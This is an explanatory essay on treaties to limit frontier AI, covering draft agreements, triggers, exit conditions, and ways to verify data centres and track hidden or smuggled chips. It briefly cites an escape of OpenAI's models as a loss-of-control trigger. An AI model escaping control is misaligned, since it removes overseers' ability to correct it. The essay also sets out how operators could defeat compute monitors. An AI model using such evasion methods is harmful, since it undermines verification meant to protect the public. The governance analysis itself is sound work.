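The most complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines several of these limits. It would stop the advance towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Nate Soares.

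The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and checks. Other powerful states could join the council later. Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but they want every country to join the coalition. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would catch up within a couple of years.

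The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Both thresholds are low. At the speeds used earlier, a thousand leading chips could reach the upper threshold in a month, and a single chip could reach the lower one in about ten months. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly four and five times the upper threshold, respectively. Scher and colleagues chose a strict limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. The parties could change both thresholds later.

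Members would also find their existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new ones as they leave the factory. Companies could keep running current models on these chips. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running a finished model or training a new one, but the methods for doing this are still under development.

Because its FLOP limits will age, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban would cover more efficient training methods on both grounds. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help to enforce it. Members would respond to countries that refused to join with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they would disrupt such a country's AI project, which could mean destroying its data centres.

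Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower could reasonably reject the agreement, although it would also guard against misuse and a destabilising race.

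The November 2025 draft was meant to halt progress before any AI system could automate AI research, but it lets existing models keep running. A year later, existing models now include some that METR thinks may have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A government that signed the draft today would therefore have to restrict what the permitted models work on as well as what people do.

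### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let AI advance much further before stopping it. It presents its design, Plan A, in a long scenario called *AI 2040*. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July, they stressed that it was a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

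In the scenario, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the United States and China lead an international agreement. Governments share data on AI research so that each can enforce the safety rules. From 2030 to 2035, they hold AI at or below the level of top human experts. They pause fully in 2035 while researchers improve safety methods, then resume in 2040 and move on to superintelligence. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one (*First look*, 2026).

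Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research from Scher and colleagues. It makes all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no company or country can secretly pull ahead. It also has the parties deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction in which each side can wreck the other's chips if the agreement fails.

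Publishing the research is safe only if nobody can use it on chips that the parties do not monitor, and Anthropic's disclosure makes that harder to believe. The LessWrong user backslashN, who raised the problem, asks whether unmonitored compute is already close to a dangerous amount. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and published improvements in training methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year. Two years later, an equivalent model needs about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a hidden site with a thousand leading chips could train it in under three months. The AI Futures Project could answer that the monitored companies would by then be well ahead, so matching a two-year-old model would give a party that cheated little advantage over a rival state. That answer addresses the balance of power but not biological weapons, because an old model remains just as helpful to a terrorist after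 better ones appear.

The plan's dates are also a problem. Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who helped write the plan, have since moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. On that forecast, a 2029 deal would come about two years late, and governments would have to bring the whole schedule forward. Holding AI at the level of top experts would also be harder than stopping well short of it, because systems at that level could do the research the limit is meant to restrain. But the higher limit would let people get far more use from AI during the wait and give safety researchers more capable systems to study. A separate problem is whether the 2035 pause could last five years.

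### Signing now and starting later

Under a conditional agreement, states would negotiate, sign and ratify limits now, but the limits would take effect only when a defined event, the trigger, occurred. Governments would then not have to start negotiating in an emergency. If they only signed the agreement now, legislatures would still have to vote on it during the emergency. The parties also have some reason to accept fair terms today, since neither can be certain that it will be ahead when the trigger occurs.

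An incident could trigger the limits. If the treaty defined the incident by deaths or damage, the parties would seldom argue about whether it had happened, but the limits would start only after a disaster. If the treaty defined it by a loss of control, the escape of OpenAI's models in July would have triggered the limits while the harm was still small.

Another possibility is a number, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70. It would be quick to measure if the developer cooperated, but it would be open to all the tricks described above.

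The trigger closest to the danger would be a finding that AI had doubled the pace of AI research. That finding would be hard to make. METR's estimate for Anthropic had such a wide range that experts could reasonably have disagreed about whether AI's contribution had reached a factor of two. The examination also took eleven weeks. At double speed, research would make about five months of progress at the old rate in that time, before anyone had ruled on whether the trigger had been met. A treaty could set the trigger lower, at 1.5 for example, which would allow more time to act but cause more false alarms.

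Someone would have to decide whether the trigger had been met. Larsen and colleagues would trust a reasonable third party with OpenAI's perplexity limits, and they note that Pachocki did not name one. If each government decided for itself, the one in the lead would have the least reason to decide that the trigger had been met. A joint council of two members would have a similar weakness, because either could block a decision. An independent panel would be fairer, but it would need evidence that companies now withhold even from METR's readers, and a great power might ignore its decision.

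Diplomats faced this problem in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto the return of United Nations sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed that once a party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China denied that the move was valid.

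An AI agreement could borrow the idea. If either government made a complaint backed by the kind of evidence the treaty specified, a pause of perhaps 60 days would start and would continue unless both agreed to lift it. The government that was ahead could not block the pause alone. But the government that was behind could use a weak complaint to stop its rival from pulling further ahead, so the treaty would need a safeguard, such as an independent panel that could dismiss a complaint within the first 60 days. Neither arrangement could force a determined government to pause, but both would make its refusal plain to everyone. That has some value, because otherwise the governments would be arguing about benchmarks in private.

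The limits in a dormant treaty would also become outdated before they took effect. If states signed a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and activated it two years later, developers could stay under the cap and still train a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at signing, assuming the same sixfold annual improvement. The technical limits should therefore be in an annex that experts revise at least once a year, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten existing limits without a new treaty. The checks would have to run even while the limits were dormant, because inspectors who started work on the day of the trigger would have no record of where the chips had been.

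### How the limits would end

Writers on AI treaties have given much more thought to imposing limits than to lifting them. Finke's July 2026 paper is an exception. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, and that only their reputations and ordinary sanctions hold them to it. Finke distinguishes between relaxation conditions, which raise the cap when someone meets them, and termination conditions, which end the agreement.

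Finke judges each possible condition by four standards, in order of importance. First, it should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to meet it by any means. Second, it should leave states enough sovereignty that they do not prefer to cheat. Third, states should be able to verify that it has been met. Fourth, it should preferably have worked in an earlier treaty. A government that trusted its partners less might put verifiability first, and would then prefer a cruder condition.

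The agreement could have no exit condition. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state could normally leave only with every party's consent, unless the parties had intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied it. A fundamental change of circumstances might also release a state, and Finke thinks one could arise if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking those inside. Such an agreement would be easy to interpret, but it might continue long after the danger had passed, and few governments would want to give up their freedom to leave.

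A fixed time limit is the simplest alternative. Everyone would know when the limits were due to end, and many treaties have ended with a conference to vote on renewal. But the date would not depend on whether AI had become safe. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the final months preparing to race, and they would know exactly when to lobby.

States could also have the right to withdraw after extraordinary events, as they do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice. About 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build a site for them, even the fastest builders would need about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up.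 This assumes a high cap, however. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run at the limit needs only a thousand chips for a month, and an outsider could put those in a building it already had.

The most accurate condition would be progress in making AI safe, but it is also the hardest to define. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for an established consensus that there are working methods for aligning superintelligence, which means giving it goals that humans would endorse. A council of experts could decide when that consensus had been reached. Finke considers asking such a council how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. A government might reject the council's answer because it cares more about unemployment than about escaped models, or because it is more willing to take risks than the experts are.

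The council could instead rule on narrower problems that the governments had chosen beforehand, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. One such problem could be finding a way to prove mathematically that an AI system meets a safety requirement. It would be easier to judge whether someone had solved that problem than whether the world was safe. But the governments might leave an essential problem off the list, and researchers could then solve every listed problem without making the world safe.

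Finke recommends two stages. In the first, the limits hold for a fixed period while a new organisation, set up on the first day, works out the conditions under which development can safely continue. In the second, those conditions determine when the cap rises. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

The main attraction of this approach is that governments could sign before agreeing on what would make AI safe, which may take years. But it postpones the hardest argument until companies will be pressing for release. The treaty should therefore specify what happens if the first period ends without agreed conditions. If the limits lapse by default, any government that wants them gone can end them by obstructing the discussions. If they continue by default, a government that wants to keep them can obstruct in the same way, and states that lose patience will have to use the withdrawal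 clause.

Whatever the conditions for raising the cap, the parties would have to raise it slowly. Suppose they held it at 10²⁴ FLOP for two years, while algorithms became six times more efficient each year despite the limits, and then moved it straight back to 10²⁶. The first models trained under the new cap could use the equivalent of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the old efficiency, 36 times what a 10²⁶ cap would have allowed when the agreement began. Algorithmic progress would also speed up a gradual schedule. If the cap rose tenfold each year and algorithms kept improving sixfold, the largest permitted model's effective compute would grow sixtyfold a year.

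## How could a state check the data centres that another declares?

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to cap training runs and exchanged lists of their data centres. An inspector visiting one would see rows of cabinets that look the same whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The inspector would need evidence of what the chips had computed, and the operator would want to supply it without revealing its models, methods or customers' data. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this and tested parts of some of them in 2025 and 2026, but none is yet reliable against a state determined to cheat.

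### What inspectors have to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the inspection of declared sites into three tasks. First, inspectors must confirm that the operator did the work it declared. If a company says it made a model by running certain code on certain data, rerunning that code on that data should produce the same model. Second, they must confirm that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, such as a low enough score on a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons. Third, they must account for all the computing at the site, because an operator could declare one job honestly and run a forbidden one beside it. For undeclared sites, states would rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence.

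A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so strengthening only one achieves little. A small violation might also fall within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that occupy thousands of leading chips for several months, and the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is far below that scale.

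Inspectors can already count chips, look for hidden cables and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. But inspections take a lot of labour and cannot show what the chips do between visits. Technical methods could fill that gap, but an undeclared cable or power line could defeat most of them, so they would still depend on inspections.

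### How to check a secret without seeing it

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. An operator can therefore give inspectors a file's hash today, which cryptographers call a commitment, without handing over the file. If the operator produces the file months later, inspectors can recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed.

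*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) describes how rival states could use commitments. For example, while a Chinese company trained a model, equipment at its data centre would produce commitments to the code, the data and the results, and American inspectors would receive only the commitments. Later the company would send the files themselves, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and secured together. Computers there would compare the files with the commitments and run the inspectors' tests on them, and only the verdict would leave the building.

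Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors provide and secure the chips in such a facility, so that the operator could not rig the tests. The operator would guard against leaks by blocking radio signals, supervising the staff and checking them for storage devices as they leave. A verdict of pass or fail is one bit of information, while a model's weights may fill a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, so inspectors could receive thousands of verdicts without getting anything close to a copy of the model. The inspectors could also keep their tests secret, which would make it harder for operators to train models to pass them.

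Harack and colleagues see two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have, and the other uses new devices in the data centre's network. States could use both, so that a flaw in the chips would not ruin the evidence from the network. Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that at least one will work. But according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the most pessimistic experts think hardware checks good enough for rival states are impossible.

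### Security features in the chip

Verification inside the chip starts with secure boot. When the chip starts up, it checks the digital signature on its basic software and runs that software only if an approved party has signed it. The software can then log each program that runs and the model and data it uses. It signs each log with a secret key stored in the chip, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the log came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

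An operator might delete an inconvenient log. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip keep a running count of the logs it has signed, in storage that the chip's owner cannot reset. If the count is 1,000 and the inspectors have received 998 logs, they know to ask about the other two.

Confidential computing protects the secrets. Normally, whoever controls a computer can read its memory. With this feature on, the hardware encrypts the memory and gives access only to a program that both parties have examined and approved. Training a large model takes many chips at once, so the links between them need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts these links. A remote user receives signed reports on the state of the processor and the AI chips, and the chips release the session keys only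 after the reports pass verification.

The UK's AI Security Institute has already used the feature to run confidential safety tests, in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. *PAL\*M* (January 2026) presented a way for Nvidia's H100 chips to certify properties of large models. MIRI's *Summary* of research on verification proposes that inspectors could also require proof that the model they tested has the same weights as the one the company uses. Otherwise a company could submit a weaker model for the test.

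Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly to protect a customer from a prying cloud company or a hacker. But in an arms control agreement, the suspect is the owner of the building, who may have a state laboratory and plenty of time alone with the chip. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that designers have given up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed, so users must trust cloud companies to guard the hardware. *PAL\*M* assumes that the chip is trustworthy and leaves physical attacks out of its scope. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would keep secrets from every state.

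Confidential computing also has a discouraging security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology and related features. Manufacturers can rarely repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Inspectors might find a hidden function by taking a finished chip apart, but this would destroy the chip, so they could check only a sample.

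Even if the chips were perfectly secure, someone would still have to write software that recognises a model or its training data when the operator has disguised them. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. For now, signed logs seem most useful where nobody expects a physical attack, such as between a company and its own government's testers.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Chips that are training a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so inspectors can learn a good deal about what the chips are doing from their traffic. The best place for a tap would be between individual chips, but those connections carry around a terabyte a second and often use a chip maker's proprietary technology, so engineers would have to redesign the connections. Taps between servers are easier to build, but they miss everything that happens inside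 each server. Traffic between servers could still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to store only random samples.

Inspectors would have to work out from those samples whether the cluster had run only the declared program. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has solved this problem. Taps also conflict with confidential computing, because a tap on an encrypted link records unreadable data. A state that wanted to use both would have to let a secured machine hold the keys, or turn the encryption off during normal operation.

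A cruder method is to restrict the traffic instead of reading it. Large training runs need very fast connections between groups of chips, so MIRI suggests capping the speed of those connections at sites that are supposed only to run finished models. This reveals no secrets, but it will work less well as developers get better at training with slow connections.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the tap at the edge of the data centre, where there is far less traffic. All data going in or out would pass through a gateway. It would overwrite the parts of each data packet in which the operator could hide a message, and send packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing could not carry one. It would then hash the contents and give the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stored the contents.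 Later, inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation to check whether the declared work produces that data.

The design does not require the two sides to agree on a chip they both trust. A simple optical splitter divides the light in a fibre, so each side can see what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed them on the way. The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so the result is random if at least one side chose at random.

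So far this is a design supported only by a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues also found that an operator could still leak a large amount of information by slightly changing the choice of words in a model's answers. Re-running the answers would limit this leak to about 0.1 bits per token, but a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could still leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes the worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the operator controls all the answers. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would shrink the leak, and DeepSeek published some in 2026.

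A gateway also checks only the data that leaves the building, so an operator could train a forbidden model and use it on site. If that model were doing AI research, its most valuable output might be a few pages describing a better algorithm, which would be far easier to slip past the gateway than a terabyte of weights. Cankaya and colleagues therefore say their device needs a separate check on what the chips inside are doing.

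### Re-running a sample of the work

In the remaining layer, inspectors repeat part of the declared work on their own trusted cluster, and sensors at the site help them judge whether the operator has declared everything. Inspectors don't need to trust the operator's chips or have access to the traffic between them.

To check a training run, they would ask the operator to save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. They would pick a random checkpoint, load it into the trusted cluster, repeat the training up to the next one and compare the result with the checkpoint the operator saved. To check a model that is answering questions, they would take a random sample of its answers and test whether the declared model would have given them. The operator's secrets stay in the cluster, under the same precautions as at a neutral data centre.

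An honest rerun of a computation may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can change the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and gave 80 different answers. Inspectors therefore need a way to distinguish rounding differences from cheating.

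DiFR checks whether text came from the declared model. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator discloses the seed, inspectors can calculate which token the model should have picked at each step. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. For each mismatch, DiFR measures how far the operator's token fell short of the expected one. A different model produces larger shortfalls than rounding errors do. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect that an operator had substituted a compressed version of the model. Checking an answer also takes less computation than generating it, because inspectors can feed the whole answer into the model at once. Karvonen and colleagues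 have released the software.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would be better. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. But Karvonen and colleagues report an estimate that the proving step alone would take about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model.

Training is harder to check than text. An operator might fabricate records in which every short stretch looks genuine, although the declared run never happened. Baker and colleagues describe several defences, such as requiring the operator to start from random weights and train on the data in a random order, both of which inspectors can verify. These defences are based on known tricks, so someone may find a new trick that defeats them. Random ordering also fails when a model generates its own training data during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning.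 Re-running is therefore least reliable for reinforcement learning, which a limit on perplexity would also miss.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose an operator declares its work in a log of many segments, 1 per cent of which are false. If inspectors always recognise a false segment when they re-run it, the chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 0.99. The chance that 300 such checks all find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment.

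The number of checks does not depend on the length of the log, so the work stays manageable. If a declared 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is divided evenly into a million segments, checking 300 of them means repeating 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A trusted cluster of 100 leading chips, running at 40 per cent of top speed, could do that in less than two days.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Inspectors must choose the segments at random, and only after the operator has committed to the whole log. Otherwise the operator could ensure the chosen segments were honest. Inspectors must also recognise every false segment they re-run. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding one would fall to 78 per cent, and they would need about 600 checks to restore it. If only 0.1 per cent of segments were false, 300 checks would find one just 26 per cent of the time. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks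 would raise this to 96 per cent. The rules must also keep the segments to a similar size, or a few enormous ones could hold most of the forbidden work.

If rounding errors made 1 per cent of genuine segments fail, even an innocent operator would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A single failure could therefore justify more checks on the same part of the log, but not an accusation. Even careful sampling of a log cannot detect work that the operator left out of it.

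### Balancing the accounts

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing the computing a state declares with what the site could have done. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of that maximum.

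10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the operator has declared 2.0 × 10²⁵, then 1.1 × 10²⁵ is unexplained. That is more than the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's legislative proposal and eleven times the limit in MIRI's draft.

But the gap may have an innocent explanation. If the chips had averaged 26 per cent of their top speed instead of 40, there would be no gap. Baker and colleagues report that the figure can range from below 1 per cent to around 90, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. Some of the chips may also have been under repair or doing other work, such as weather forecasting. And training programs often calculate the same thing twice because that is faster than storing the answer, so the chips perform more operations than the model needs.

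Inspectors could narrow the range by running the declared program on the trusted cluster and measuring how efficiently it can use the chips. They would also have to guard against exaggeration, because an operator could hide other work by overstating how much permitted work it had done. The calculation therefore relies on an honest count of the chips, their correct top speed, a good estimate of their efficiency and a separate check that the declared work took place.

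It also requires great precision. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP at this site, the accounts must balance to within about a third, and to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP, they must balance to within about 3 per cent. At a site with 100,000 chips, ruling out the smaller run would require a balance to within 0.3 per cent, so the largest data centres are the hardest to audit this closely, even though they are the easiest to find.

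### What a power meter can reveal

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so a meter on the power supply gives inspectors a measurement that doesn't pass through the operator's chips or software. But the energy per operation varies with the type of numbers the chip is multiplying, its voltage and where it stores its data, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose a declared job could plausibly use anything from 100 to 130 megawatt-hours. The operator runs it on 100 and uses the other 30 for hidden work. The meter shows 130, which inspectors have to accept. If each hidden operation needs half as much energy as a declared one, the operator has done 60 per cent more computing than it declared.

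Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turned this reasoning into a formula and measured the ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. They express the hidden work that a meter cannot rule out as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, which is above one because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but they also found a schedule that could actually hide at least 0.41. The fraction fell as low as 0.059 when inspectors could re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed and the operator accepted further restrictions.

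If those figures carried over to the data centre in the example, the operator could still hide 0.059 × 7.8 × 10²⁵, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even in the best case. A power meter combined with re-running could then rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴ FLOP. A meter alone could rule out neither. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the meter is perfect and that the operator did the work it declared, so the checks on individual segments remain essential.

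Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of the power draw than from the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip was sometimes idle or running a small language model, which counted as permitted work, and sometimes training, either openly or in one of five disguises. Software modelled the current during permitted work and flagged anything that differed. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, in every disguise. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

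The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but if 10,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A rate calculated from one alarm is very uncertain, but a large site would need a much lower rate or a way to combine readings from many chips. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor cannot distinguish forbidden training from a harmless physics calculation that somebody forgot to declare.

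Earlier researchers used examples of training to teach software to recognise it. Kimpson reports that two such studies in 2026 reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43 per cent for some disguises the software had never seen. If inspectors teach the monitor only the permitted work, they don't have to anticipate every disguise, but they do need a clean recording of that work, made on the operator's own chips. If they forget to record a permitted job, the monitor will normally sound almost constantly whenever that job runs, and they will notice the mistake. If the operator does some forbidden training during the recording, the monitor can later fail to detect such training, with no sign that anything is wrong.

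Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run some training of their own to check that the monitor detects it. These test runs should be well disguised, because a monitor that has lost some sensitivity may still detect obvious training.

A single power meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the regular rhythm that training produces as the chips repeat the same steps. Their software follows that rhythm as it drifts and could find training hidden among declared work. They tested it only on simulated power readings, not in a real building with cooling systems and many smaller jobs.

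Detailed sensor readings could reveal more than a state intended, since researchers have worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet a simple, open design for the sensors and that the operator take some of them apart to look for hidden functions. They also suggest that inspectors read the data on site, under supervision and without an internet connection.

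### Pilots

Two companies have begun to try these methods on racks of real AI chips. Amodo, which supplied the chip and sensor for Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with instruments for testing verification methods. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This independence matters because in Kimpson's experiment the same researcher chose both the detector and the disguises. None of those disguises adapted to the detector, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would study the detector first.

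## How could hidden chips and secret research be found?

Inspectors can only check a data centre if they know it exists. A state could open its declared sites to inspection and train a forbidden model on chips it had not declared. To guard against this, its rivals would have to estimate how many AI chips the world has made, find out where they went, and look for buildings and people that the declarations leave out. Together these methods would probably expose a secret project big enough to compete with the leading AI companies, but they could easily miss one with a few hundred chips, which is enough for a good deal of research.

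### Counting from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. Developers can now train one model across several buildings, so a search for one enormous site might find nothing. The chip supply chain is also narrow. A handful of companies, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, manufacture the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the best factories rely on to print the finest circuits. Leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and three companies make most of it.

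Inspectors could check one supplier's figures against another's. Suppose each chip of a certain model uses eight stacks of memory, and memory makers have sold 80 million stacks for it. That is enough for ten million chips. If the designer reports only nine million, eight million stacks are unaccounted for. They may be in storage, scrapped or in undeclared chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes public estimates of this kind for memory, packaging and advanced circuits. Treaty inspectors would need the factories' own records, including how many chips were defective.

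For now, outsiders track AI chips mostly by counting sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations a second. The top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. It covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), leaves out smaller ones, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* quotes Epoch AI figures that put the leading designers' total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents. That total is already out of date, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in a year.

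A register would be more exact. Each chip would get a serial number at the factory, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors would visit to check the chips against the register and install cameras. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a first inventory of a few owners could cover most of it. If the stock kept growing 2.6 times a year, chips registered at the factory would make up 85 per cent of it two years after the register began, and the other 15 per cent would be chips that already existed when it began.

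### How many chips have already gone missing?

Without a chip register, American export controls have not prevented smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

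Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated the number of dealers in China and multiplied by what each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the first method depends on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based that guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

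Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In March 2026, American prosecutors accused a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro of directing a $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China through a sham company (Fortune, 2026). The cofounder has pleaded not guilty. In the other case, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference may have an innocent explanation. An inspectorate would also compare purchases with the chips on site, and would have the right to ask where any missing chips had gone.

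Trade records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchasing records and 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of the alleged Supermicro scheme. Customs records also cannot reveal the chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, because those chips don't have to cross a border. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated its figures for AI computing clusters in China as a lower bound because so little information is public.

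A treaty might deal with smuggled chips better than export controls have. Buyers of these chips are breaking American rules but not Chinese ones, and under a treaty China would have promised to find the chips itself. An amnesty would probably lead owners to register many of them. But if China wanted a secret reserve, smuggled chips would be the obvious ones to use, because they are already missing from everyone's records.

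### What a missing 1 per cent could train

Suppose inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and a single state held the other 200,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100's advertised speed as about 15,800 on the scale that American export rules use, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. With 16-bit numbers, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, in a year they perform

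200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

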